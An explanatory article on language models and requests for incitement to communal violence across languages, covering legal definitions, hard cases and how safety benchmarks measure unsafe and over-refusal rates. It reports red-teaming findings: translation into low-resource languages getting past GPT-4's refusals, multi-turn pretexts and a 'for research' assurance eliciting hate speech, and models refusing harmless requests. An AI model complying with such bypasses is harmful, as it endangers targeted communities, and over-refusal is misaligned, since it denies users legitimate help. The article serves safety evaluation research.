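# Language models and incitement to violence across languages

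## What incitement is, and how language models are trained to refuse it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text on request in dozens of languages. Some users ask them for incitement, which is speech that urges an audience to commit violence, discrimination or hostility against a group. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but the training works better in some languages than in others. This unevenness matters most for communal violence, meaning violence between groups defined by religion, ethnicity, caste or language. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context* (Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues, 2025) lists recent outbreaks in India, Myanmar and Bangladesh. People in those places mostly spread rumours in languages other than English.

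### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. At this stage, the model will continue a call to riot as fluently as a recipe.

Safety training comes afterwards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its responses earn high predicted scores. If the comparisons include harmful requests and people prefer the response that declines, the model learns to refuse, which means responding without producing what the user asked for. According to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), companies usually then have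 their staff try to get past the safeguards, which is called red-teaming, and fix the weaknesses they find with further training or with filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

A refusal that arises this way is a learned tendency. Some developers write out principles for the model to follow, but training does not guarantee that the model will apply a definition of incitement as a judge would. It may therefore write a call to riot, or refuse to discuss one with a teacher. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

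Language matters because both stages depend on data. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training and testing models, however many people speak it. The classification that Yong and colleagues borrow puts about 94% of the world's languages in this class, with around 1.2 billion speakers between them. It counts 4.5% as mid-resource and 1.5% as high-resource. Bengali is only mid-resource despite being one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, while Hindi counts as high-resource even though it has much less labelled data than raw text.

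Low-resource languages lack not only raw text but also the human judgments about harmful requests that safety training needs. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, found that developers designed most existing methods and tests for high-resource languages, especially English. This is a particular problem when a model has learned enough of a language to follow a harmful request but has not learned to refuse it in that language.

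Yong and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could happen in a leading commercial model. They translated 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public English test set, into twelve languages and gave them to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They then translated the responses back into English and labelled each by hand as engaging with the request, rejecting it, or unclear. Under 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. Among the high- and mid-resource languages, Bengali had the highest rate, at 13%.

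The study's best-known figure is 79%, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages, as they would for a user who tried each in turn. Lemofouet and colleagues compare it with a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages, but that figure is for single languages. The gap is still large when the other groups are pooled in the same way, at 22% for mid-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones.

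AdvBench covers many kinds of harm, and low-resource translation succeeded most often on terrorism (bomb-making, for instance), financial manipulation and misinformation, so the 79% figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 would have written a call to communal violence. About two thirds of the responses in Hmong and Guarani were unclear because the model repeated itself, misread the request, or only translated it. Those responses were harmless because the model was bad at the language, and that protection disappears as models improve. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the experiment is best read as the start of a line of research.

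### Three standards for incitement

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The article leaves much undefined, and national laws differ widely in how they interpret it. A series of expert workshops therefore produced the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document with a six-part test for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime.

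Under the Rabat test, a court considers six factors: the social and political context at the time; the speaker's standing with the audience; intent; the content and form of the speech, including how provocative and direct it was; its extent, meaning how far it travelled and whether its audience had the means to act; and the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was. Negligence and recklessness are not enough to establish intent, because the article concerns advocacy and incitement, and merely passing material along is neither. Incitement is an inchoate crime, which means it is complete before anyone acts on it. The court has to find only a reasonable probability that the speech would have led fairly directly to action against the group. UN guidance for field offices, which the Carter Center reproduces, requires all six factors to be met for a criminal offence.

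American law is narrower. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may forbid advocacy of force only where the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also likely to produce it. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader who said, at a filmed rally where some participants carried guns, that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing the white race. The Court threw out the conviction because the Ohio statute punished mere advocacy. Quoting an earlier case, it distinguished teaching that violence is justified from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action".

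In the early 2000s Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, noticed that leaders in quite different countries had used strikingly similar rhetoric in the months and years before mass violence. She called it dangerous speech, meaning any expression, in words or images, that can make its audience more likely to approve of violence against another group or take part in it. The project has catalogued recurring features, or hallmarks, of such speech. The most familiar is dehumanisation, in which speakers describe people as vermin or disease. But the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016), a guide to countering dangerous speech, states that "the message by itself cannot make speech dangerous". The danger also depends on an influential speaker, a receptive audience, a medium that makes people more likely to believe the message or spread it, and a context in which violence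 is already close.

The three standards disagree on more than the degree of strictness.

| | Article 20(2) with the Rabat test | *Brandenburg* | Dangerous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Required; recklessness is not enough | Required: speech "directed to" the result | Not required |
| Harm in view | Discrimination, hostility or violence, arising from national, racial or religious hatred | Any lawless action | Violence against members of another group, or approval of it |
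| Nearness of the harm | Reasonable probability, with imminence weighed | Imminent and likely | Any increase in risk |
| Purpose | Threshold for a criminal offence | Limit on what the state may punish | Study and prevention |

The threat in the Klan leader's speech was conditional and had no date, so it is hard to call the lawless action imminent. A prosecutor would have a stronger case under the Rabat test, since the hatred was racial and television later carried the film to a national audience, but would still have to show that an attack was a probable and fairly direct result. Benesch's framework, which carries no criminal penalties, would let an analyst call the speech dangerous based almost entirely on its armed and willing audience.

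That last point explains most of the disagreement. A monitor watching for early signs of a massacre can use a wide definition, because a false alarm does little harm. A wide definition in criminal law is dangerous, and the Rabat document contains a warning that broad incitement laws invite arbitrary use. The list of groups is harder to explain. Article 20(2) lists nation, race and religion but not caste or language, though a good deal of communal violence is between castes or language groups.

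### What incitement is not

Hate speech is closely related to incitement but distinct from it. A text may call a minority filthy and treacherous without asking anyone to do anything about it. Such a text can still be unlawful. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center allows states to restrict some biased expression below the incitement threshold, provided that the restriction has a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and no more reach than it needs. Telling hate speech and incitement apart is harder than it sounds. In *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*, Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 posts from a collection of about 420,000 on Twitter and had people who identify as Asian label each for hatred and, separately, for explicit or implicit promotion of violence. The labellers agreed with one another somewhat less about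 violence than about hatred. Automatic classifiers did much worse on violence, reaching an F1 score of 0.69 for violence-provoking posts and 0.89 for hateful ones. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how many flagged posts are correct with how many of the right posts get flagged. A system that is good at spotting hatred may therefore miss much of the incitement.

Tests of language models often fail to separate incitement from other hateful language. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators regularly skip defining contested concepts. They tried using a language model to help with this step, with hate-based rhetoric as one example. The resulting specification grouped derogatory, dehumanising, threatening and inciting language as "hate expression". The expert who assessed it gave it 1 out of 5 for clarity,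 and gave the same mark to the version the researchers had drawn by hand from earlier scholarship. A test that measures "hate" with such a category counts insults and calls to attack alike.

Fear speech aims to make an audience afraid of an ethnic or religious group, often for the audience's own existence. Antoine Buyse of Utrecht University, whose argument appears in *Fear speech can be more dangerous than hate speech* (2014), holds that sowing extreme fear leads to violent escalation far more directly than sowing hate does. Verma and colleagues cite research on Gab, a loosely moderated social network, where users who posted fear speech had more influence than those who posted hate speech, perhaps because their posts read as argument rather than abuse. Fear speech may also be harder for a language model to detect, because it doesn't need to contain insults, and a calm, apparently factual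 paragraph has few of the surface signs of most harmful requests.

Political propaganda is meant to win support for a party, a leader or a policy. It may be false and ugly without urging anyone to harm others. It becomes incitement when it urges its audience to act against a group. In a bad election campaign, the same leaflet can be both propaganda and incitement.

The two remaining related categories, attack planning and radicalisation, differ from incitement in who is meant to read the text. Attack planning is help for a person who has already decided on violence and needs no persuading, such as advice on which weapon, building or time to choose. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, both tested chatbots for this kind of help in 2026. In radicalisation by a chatbot, the model reinforces or hardens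 the user's own views over the course of a conversation. The Christchurch Call Foundation's 2026 Elevate benchmark tests for this. With incitement, the user is normally the author or distributor of the text, and the intended audience never sees the chatbot. A model might be excellent at refusing to discuss weapons and still write a sermon that incites a congregation to attack people nearby.

### Four hard cases

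A user might ask a model to write a call to a lawful protest. The text will name a grievance, a place and a time, and will urge people to come. It meets none of the three standards, because nobody in it urges or prepares an attack, but it looks very like violent mobilisation content, which is material meant to bring people together to attack a group or place. Refusing to write it is over-refusal, and does real harm. According to a paper in the archive of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, denying expression can itself raise the risk of mass violence by closing off peaceful ways to settle grievances. The case is harder if the lawful protest is to take place outside a minority's place of worship a day after a killing. The words are the same and the organisers may be sincere, so the text is still not incitement under either legal test, but an analyst of dangerous speech would be worried.

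A novelist who needs a villain's speech presents the reverse problem. The text urges violence, sometimes persuasively, but the author is addressing readers rather than a mob and intends no attack, so neither legal standard covers it. In practice, the risk depends on how closely the speech is tied to the story. A speech against an invented people in an invented city is of little use outside the book. But if the villain addresses a real community in a real town, and the user wants only the speech with no scene around it, the text would work just as well as incitement on a messaging app, and the novel serves only to justify the request.

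A language model should help a historian who asks about Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, the Rwandan station whose 1994 broadcasts were so inflammatory that Western forces considered jamming its signal, though they did not. Explaining what its announcers said, why listeners believed them and which hallmarks recur is scholarship about incitement. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) notes in *Special considerations for hate speech* that direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime under the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, but the gravity of the subject is no reason to refuse to discuss it. The model should refuse to write a new broadcast in the station's style about a living group, because the response would itself be incitement. Translating an original broadcast is a harder case, because courts and scholars need such translations but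 the translated words are as violent as the originals.

The last case is a false rumour. A message reports that members of one community have desecrated a holy object and that people are gathering at a certain crossroads, but it does not urge anyone to act. Read literally, it falls outside the definition of incitement, and a court applying *Brandenburg* would struggle to find that it was "directed to" violence, especially if the sender believed the story. Someone who passes it on recklessly commits no offence under the Rabat test either. The case is easy in Benesch's framework, because intent does not matter there. The Holocaust museum's guide uses a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack as its example of speech that can be dangerous even if no one meant it to be.

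Events in Bangladesh suggest that the literal reading is too narrow. In 2021, during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja, an image that purported to show a Quran placed in a Hindu temple spread on social media. Khondoker and colleagues report that at least 150 people were injured and crowds attacked 80 temples in the violence that followed. The order of events does not establish how much of the violence the image caused. But the image made a factual claim and gave no instruction, so a safeguard that looked only for instructions would have let it through. Violent mobilisation content therefore needs its own name. The term covers a rumour with a meeting place if the author's purpose is to assemble attackers, whether or not the text contains an imperative.

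### Why the request alone does not settle it

In each of these cases the verdict depended on something outside the text. Suppose someone messages the neighbourhood that strangers were near the school this afternoon and that people will meet at the bridge at nine. In a quiet town, six parents turn up. In a town where a story about kidnappers from a particular minority has circulated for a week, and where a crowd beat a man yesterday, the same message may bring out two hundred people looking for members of that minority. The sender's state of mind may be the same in both towns. Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point in a First World War case, when he upheld a conviction over newspaper articles that had circulated "in quarters where a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame".

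The articles criticized the war effort, and Justice William O. Douglas quoted the phrase in *Brandenburg* as part of a complaint that judges had used vague claims of danger to jail dissenters. Context can make innocent-looking words dangerous, but people in power can also use it as an excuse to punish words they dislike. A developer who tells a model to be wary of anything about a tense region runs a similar risk.

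A language model applying the Rabat factors in a judge's place has full information on only one of the six, the content and form of the speech, which it either has been given or will write itself. For context, it has what the user chose to mention and whatever its training text or a web search provides about the town, which may be nothing for a small place and a low-resource language. It cannot establish the speaker's standing, since the account may belong to a schoolboy or to a preacher with forty thousand followers. For intent, it must rely on the user's own description, which the user can easily invent. The speech has not yet spread, so its extent is unknown, and its likelihood of causing harm depends on all the other factors.

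A more basic mismatch is that the Rabat document describes incitement as a relation between a speaker, the object of the speech and an audience, and that relation does not yet exist when a user types a request, because no one has published anything. A court judges a single act after the fact, with witnesses, whereas a model has to respond beforehand, and it receives much the same words from a novelist, a trainer of content moderators and someone who plans to send the text out to incite violence. Safety training is therefore closer to setting a policy for everyone who might send that request than to judging any one of them. Any such policy will produce some over-refusal and some harmful compliance, and a legal definition does not determine the right balance between them.

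Even the content, the one available factor, is hard to judge. Khondoker and colleagues trained a Bengali language model specifically to recognise text that incites communal violence, using about 12,800 expert-labelled comments from social media. It reached an average F1 score of 0.60 across the categories, and 0.63 after they added more examples and combined several models. It made some of its mistakes with high confidence and had trouble distinguishing communal terms from closely related harmless ones. The rarest categories had very few examples, which partly explains the low score. This classifier was built for one language and one harm, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has to make the same judgment alongside its other tasks, in whatever language a request arrives. Researchers also have to make it when they decide which of the chatbot's responses count towards its unsafe rate. That rate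 is the share of responses that contain the harmful material, out of all responses to requests the chatbot should have refused.

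## How an unsafe response is counted

The unsafe rate is a simple fraction:

*unsafe rate = responses containing the harmful material ÷ responses to all requests the model should have refused*

Most papers use the term "attack success rate" for the percentage of requests for which a model produces harmful material. The cross-lingual gap is the rate in another language minus the rate in English. For example, a model that produces harmful material for 18% of requests in English and 41% of the same requests in Yoruba has a gap of 23 percentage points. To measure these rates, researchers have to write the requests, translate them, collect the responses and label each one. An error at any of these steps can create or hide a gap if it affects one language more than the other.

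### Writing and translating the requests

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, or standard test sets, 27 of them on safety. One of them, FLAMES, consists of adversarial Chinese prompts that draw on Chinese values and social norms. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 53% of these, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two Chinese test sets with simpler prompts. All three sets are in Chinese, so the difference came largely from the choice of prompts. Subtracting a rate for Bengali on one benchmark from a rate for Hindi on another therefore does not give a reliable measure of the gap between the languages.

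A fair comparison needs the same requests in every language, and most researchers get them by translating from English, which can change the content they want to test. When SafetyBench tried ChatGPT as a translator, it refused to translate some unsafe passages and altered others. If a translation softens a request, the model may be right to answer it, and the unsafe rate falls although the model is no safer. A bad translation can also raise the rate by losing the word that would have made the model refuse. Such errors are common in unrevised translations. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, started with an error rate of 71% in Bengali and reduced it to 12% through several rounds of revision.

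*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that some types of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. Incitement is probably one of the types that translate less well, because it often depends on a local epithet, a place name or an allusion to an earlier killing.

Bad translation does not seem to explain most of the cross-lingual gap. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation, about −0.10, between the quality of a prompt's translation and the size of its gap. But poorly translated prompts had a much larger average gap (0.58 on the paper's scale, against 0.13 for well translated ones) and were unusually common among the most extreme cases. So a language's average gap may be sound even when its most extreme examples are translation errors.

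Researchers can avoid translation by having native speakers write the prompts, but a prompt built around local grievances differs from an English one in both language and framing. They also have to decide which variety of the language to use, since a rumour on a neighbourhood messaging group is unlikely to be written in formal prose. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks did not account for dialect or for code-mixing, in which speakers switch languages within a sentence.

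### Collecting the responses

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a speech inciting violence the next. Researchers often set the randomness to zero and collect one response per request, which makes the experiment easier to repeat but doesn't show how responses would vary with the usual randomness.

Some studies make several attempts at each request and count it as successful if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 14% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that a cumulative rate like this reflects the extra attempts and does not mean that any single attempt is more effective. The 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 was a cumulative rate over four languages. Cumulative rates are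 useful because someone determined to get material that incites violence will try more than once, but only when they are reported alongside the rate per attempt and use the same number of attempts in every language.

### Labelling them

The easiest way to label responses is to search them for phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as an apology followed by "cannot assist". This misses refusals that are worded unexpectedly, and it misses nearly all refusals in languages for which nobody has compiled a list of phrases. It can also count a response as a refusal when it opens with an apology but then provides the inciting speech.

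Many researchers now use a language model, called a judge model, to read each response and label it as safe or unsafe. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, 23 of which used language models as evaluators. Scoring was entirely automated in 26 of the studies and done entirely by people in only 4.

A judge tends to be weakest in the languages where the tested model is weakest. WildGuard, a guard model (a separate classifier that screens requests or responses for harmful content), reached an F1 score of 79% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2% on Tamil, according to figures that Mustafa and Wu cite. Researchers who use WildGuard as a judge may therefore translate the responses back into English first, as *Minionese* (2026) did, but this adds another translation that can go wrong.

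Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judge models give a response the same label in every language. They took GPT-4o Mini's responses to 56 requests about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime, used software to translate them from English into five languages, and gave all the versions to six judge models. They measured consistency across languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). Alpha was between 0.86 and 0.99 when the judges assessed whether GPT-4o Mini had refused, but only between 0.37 and 0.80 when they assessed whether the response was safe.

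The judge with the lowest score, Command-A, still gave matching labels about 95% of the time. Raw agreement can be that high while alpha is that low only if nearly all the labels are the same, so these matches are weak evidence of good judgment. The task was also fairly easy, since GPT-4o Mini mostly answered these requests with refusals or standard disclaimers. A judge that recognises a refusal in Telugu might still miss a call to attack phrased as a rumour.

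Comparisons with human labellers give mixed results. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that people and the judge agreed on more than 92% of 1,280 responses, averaged over ten languages. But this is raw agreement, and if 8% of a set of responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe will also agree with people 92% of the time. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint test by government AI safety institutes, people and the judge disagreed on 15–36% of one model's results, depending on the language, and on 23–41% of another's. These figures do not apply directly to incitement, because the institutes were testing agents, which carry out tasks instead of only writing text. One relevant error was that the judge recorded an "outright refusal" in a case where it had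 recognised that the agent had begun the task.

In an earlier joint exercise on conversation, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), each institute had people check the judge's labels in its own language. Few researchers do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers tended to trust judges too much outside English and usually relied on a single judge. Only four of the papers concerned safety or toxicity.

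### Refusal, compliance, misunderstanding and confusion

A label of safe or unsafe is too coarse for a model that barely knows the language. At least four things can happen when someone asks it for incitement:

- **Refusal:** the model declines.
- **Compliance:** it understands the request and responds to it. The response is usually harmful, but the model may write an appeal for calm instead.
- **Failure to understand:** it writes something coherent that answers a different request.
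- **Confused output:** it repeats the prompt, translates it, switches to another language, or produces gibberish.

Researchers who use only two labels differ on where to put the last two outcomes. In *Minionese*, any response that the classifier does not recognise as a refusal counts as a successful attack, so gibberish can raise the unsafe rate. In other studies, only harmful content counts as unsafe, so gibberish lowers the rate.

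*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) uses 400 openly harmful prompts about Nigeria, each in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers wrote the English prompts or adapted them to Nigeria before translation, so all three versions have the same local content. For Yoruba, a linguist corrected a draft from Google Translate, while a native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts from scratch. There are 100 prompts in each of four categories: hate and abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. The political category includes material meant to inflame ethnic tension, but none of the four isolates incitement.

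The study tested six models, all more than a year old when it appeared. Two native speakers per language scored each response separately for harm and for comprehension, and a third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 responses, 120 for each model in each language. The comprehension rate is the share of requests that the model showed it had understood.

| Model | English: unsafe / understood | Yoruba: unsafe / understood | Pidgin: unsafe / understood |
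|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% / 68% | 25% / 28% | 48% / 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% / 98% | 6% / 92% | 12% / 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% / 50% | 41% / 72% | 23% / 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% / 74% | 31% / 31% | 31% / 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 82% | 11% / 8% | 46% / 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% / 99% | 1% / 8% | 28% / 87% |

Averaged over the six models, the unsafe rate was 26% in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. The rate was lowest in Yoruba mainly because the models often failed to understand the request, not because they refused more. They refused under 10% of requests in Yoruba, compared with 36% in English. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the prompt over and over, and Aya 101 answered one request with a long string of greetings.

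Qwen3 32B, the extreme case, refused 1% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful responses to another 1%. Its unsafe rate in Yoruba is 1% if only harmful content counts and 99% if everything except a refusal counts. Neither rate is much use without knowing that the model understood only 8% of the requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low unsafe rate in Yoruba, at 6%, but it understood 92% of the requests, so its low rate is evidence that its safety training carried over.

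GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, refused 47% of requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and its unsafe rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba. With 120 responses in each language, the 95% interval for that difference is about 12 to 34 points if the two samples are treated as independent, so the difference is probably real. Llama 3.1 8B's 12-point rise from English to Pidgin is less certain because its interval just includes zero.

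Comparing raw unsafe rates across languages can mislead when a model understands more requests in one language than in another. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in a low-resource language, understands 28 and gives harmful responses to 14 of those. Its raw unsafe rate is 14%, but its rate among the requests it understood is 50%. Now suppose it receives the same requests in English, understands all 100 and gives harmful responses to 20. The raw rates make the low-resource language look safer, at 14% against 20%, but the model is two and a half times as likely to produce harmful material in that language once it understands the request. If a later version understood 90 of the low-resource requests and gave harmful responses to the same share of them, it would give 45 harmful responses.

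The raw rate describes what users can get from the model today. The rate among understood requests is a better guide to what they might get from its successor, though an imperfect one, because the 28 requests the model understood are probably the simplest and it may treat harder ones differently. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that Shen and colleagues had already separated the share of responses that were relevant from the share that were harmful.

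The same division would give wrong results for the table above. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 11% of the Yoruba requests and understood only 8%, so some of its harmful responses must have been to requests it had not understood. The labellers may have counted slurs that it merely repeated from the prompt. GPT-4o Mini has a comprehension rate of 50% in English, but it is unlikely to have misunderstood half of the requests. The rate is close to the share that it did not refuse (53%), so the labellers may have decided that a curt refusal did not show understanding. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English requests and still has a comprehension rate of 98%, which suggests that the labellers treated its refusals differently. To calculate the rate of harmful responses among understood requests, researchers would have to report how many requests each model both understood and answered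 harmfully, and how they treated refusals.

A volunteer team describes a related problem in Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary blog post about Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. The team wrote harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, and gave the judge model a third label, "confused", for responses that were incoherent, were in the wrong language, or treated the prompt as something to translate. About 30% of the original model's responses were confused, compared with 44–45% in models the team had trained further on harmful English data. A test with two labels would have rated the original model 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the requests.

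As models get better at mixed language, those confused responses will turn into refusals or compliance, and the Cohere Labs team does not claim to know which. On its figures, the original model's unsafe rate could end up anywhere between 4% and 34%. The post gives no sample sizes, so these percentages are rough. The team also counts a response in the wrong language as confusion, whereas Anyanwu and colleagues counted a model as having understood a Yoruba prompt if it replied in English but addressed the content.

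### Five refusals out of five

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, is one of very few benchmarks with a category for communal violence. The category covers prompts that ask for content inciting violence between religious or caste communities. It belongs to a module of harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. In a pilot published in July 2026, five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) each refused every request in that module.

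Each model's 100% is based on five responses. A model with a true unsafe rate of 52% would refuse five requests in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), so 52% is the upper end of the usual 95% interval. The pilot is therefore consistent both with a model that never writes incitement and with one that complies about half the time. Fifty refusals out of 50 would lower the upper end to about 7%, and 300 out of 300 would lower it to about 1%.

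The result is even less informative about communal violence, which is one of six categories in the module, along with cybercrime, financial fraud, misinformation, harassment and deepfakes. Each model was given only five prompts, so it was not tested on at least one category, which may have been communal violence. The published score is one figure for the whole module. Five prompts are also too few to show much about five languages, and the paper recommends a larger test that looks at each language separately. Larger tests in Indian languages exist, including IndicSafe.

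The labelling is another weak point. The software first looks for keywords and passes unclear cases to a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the five models under test. On the benchmark's own multiple-choice questions in 16 languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. It also got all five English questions wrong, so the low score may partly reflect how the software extracted its answers. Either way, the judge's labels in Tamil or Telugu need to be checked against native speakers' labels before anyone relies on them.

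The same pilot tested the models in three-turn conversations, in which the user builds up to the harmful request under a pretext. Resistance ranged from 40% (two refusals in five) for DeepSeek-R1 14B to 80% (four in five) for Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M 24B. The 95% intervals largely overlap, running from about 5% to 85% for the lowest score and from 28% to 99% for the highest. A Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gave a p-value of 0.52, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. The paper attributes DeepSeek's low score to the long reasoning it produces before answering, but a result from five conversations cannot support that explanation.

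The evidence that models refuse less often in conversations than when asked directly is somewhat stronger. Across all five models, refusals fell from 25 out of 25 for direct requests to 16 out of 25 in conversations. A drop that large would be unlikely to happen by chance if the 25 responses were independent, but they probably are not, since the models may all have received the same five prompts. Pressure over several turns may weaken refusals, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

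A model can also score 100% by refusing everything. To detect this, *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones and counts refusals of both. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review measure over-refusal systematically. One of the five, LinguaSafe, found that Claude was less likely to give harmful responses in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to refuse harmless requests in those languages. In another study, a filter that blocks text with statistically unusual wording stopped 87% of harmless Bengali queries.

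Mustafa and Wu recommend natively written prompts, separate results for each language, harm categories that come from the communities concerned, and a count of wrongly refused requests. For incitement, a sound measurement would report the following in each language:

- the unsafe rate for incitement alone, with the definition that the labellers used and the version of each model;
- the number of refusals, harmful responses, harmless responses, misunderstandings and confused outputs, and the unsafe rate among understood requests;
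- the number of different prompts and of attempts per prompt, with a confidence interval for every rate;
- who wrote or translated the prompts, and whether they include everyday and mixed language;
- how often the labels matched those of native speakers, after correcting for chance;
- how often the model refused harmless twins, such as a call to a lawful protest.

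## What models do when asked directly in different languages

In a plain request, the user asks for something in one language, without a pretext, coded text or tampering. Researchers have rarely tested plain requests for incitement alone. The studies in this section measured hate speech, propaganda or a mixture of harms, and none gives an unsafe rate for incitement in two languages. Their results are less consistent than the GPT-4 experiment of 2023 would suggest. The gap in safety between languages is large for some models and very small for others, and some models are least safe in English.

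### Hate speech about Ethiopians, requested in English

Ethnic hostility in Ethiopia has spread through social media, and language models handle the country's main languages badly, so it is an obvious place to look for a cross-lingual gap. *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested whether models would write hate speech about Ethiopians and whether they could recognise it in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna and English. The paper reports that every model tested would write hate speech "with minimal resistance".

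The researchers promise in the introduction to test writing in all four languages, but they made every request in English and list requests in the other languages as future work. The failure they found was in English, with Ethiopian targets, so it isn't evidence that safety training fails in Ethiopian languages. Results in Amharic could have been worse, better or the same.

Researchers asked five models for "profiled" hate speech, meaning hate speech aimed at a person of a given ethnicity, gender or other identity, and gave them examples to follow. The models were GPT-4o and four small models that anyone can download: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 1.8B. Two native English speakers with experience of hate speech research then assessed the responses. Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen complied at once and explained, without being asked, how their text met the request. GPT-4o and Llama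 3 hesitated until the researchers assured them that the request was for research. Because that assurance is a mild pretext, only the results for Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen come from something close to a plain request.

The paper gives only a yes or no for each model, so it shows that these models can produce hate speech but not how often they would. Its definition of hate speech includes incitement, but the results don't separate it from other types. The published examples are insults and stereotypes, mostly about women, and none calls for violence.

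The languages do differ in the other half of the study, which tested whether models recognize hateful comments. The researchers took 1,000 comments per language from YouTube and TikTok, half of them hateful, and asked ten models to label each one. GPT-4o caught 86% of the hateful comments in English, 32% in Tigrigna, 21% in Amharic, 8% in Afaan Oromo, and 15% of those that mixed English with an Ethiopian language. Its overall accuracy in the three Ethiopian languages was between 47% and 51%, about the same as random guessing.

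Mistral 7B had the best F1 score in each Ethiopian language, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its 67% in Amharic is the score a program would get by calling every comment hateful. DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 12B have identical figures, to two decimal places, in English and in Tigrigna, and DeepSeek's Amharic figures reappear as Llama's for Afaan Oromo. This looks like a copying error, so ignoring both models' results would be safer.

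A model that cannot recognise hatred in Afaan Oromo might also fail to recognise a request for it. But it might also be too weak in the language to write anything usable, as several models were in the Yoruba tests described earlier. Nobody can tell which effect is stronger without making the requests in Afaan Oromo. A later policy paper, *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2026), argues from the same two weaknesses that Ethiopia's national AI policy has gaps on local languages and safeguards against misuse.

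### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses 500 prompts written in English by a team with regional expertise. Native speakers translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu, for a total of 6,000 prompts. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28. The set for each language includes 45 prompts each on religious hate or provocation, gender and caste discrimination, and political manipulation, plus 125 harmless controls. The religious category includes calls for violence, and the political category includes incitement against groups, but neither has a separate score for incitement.

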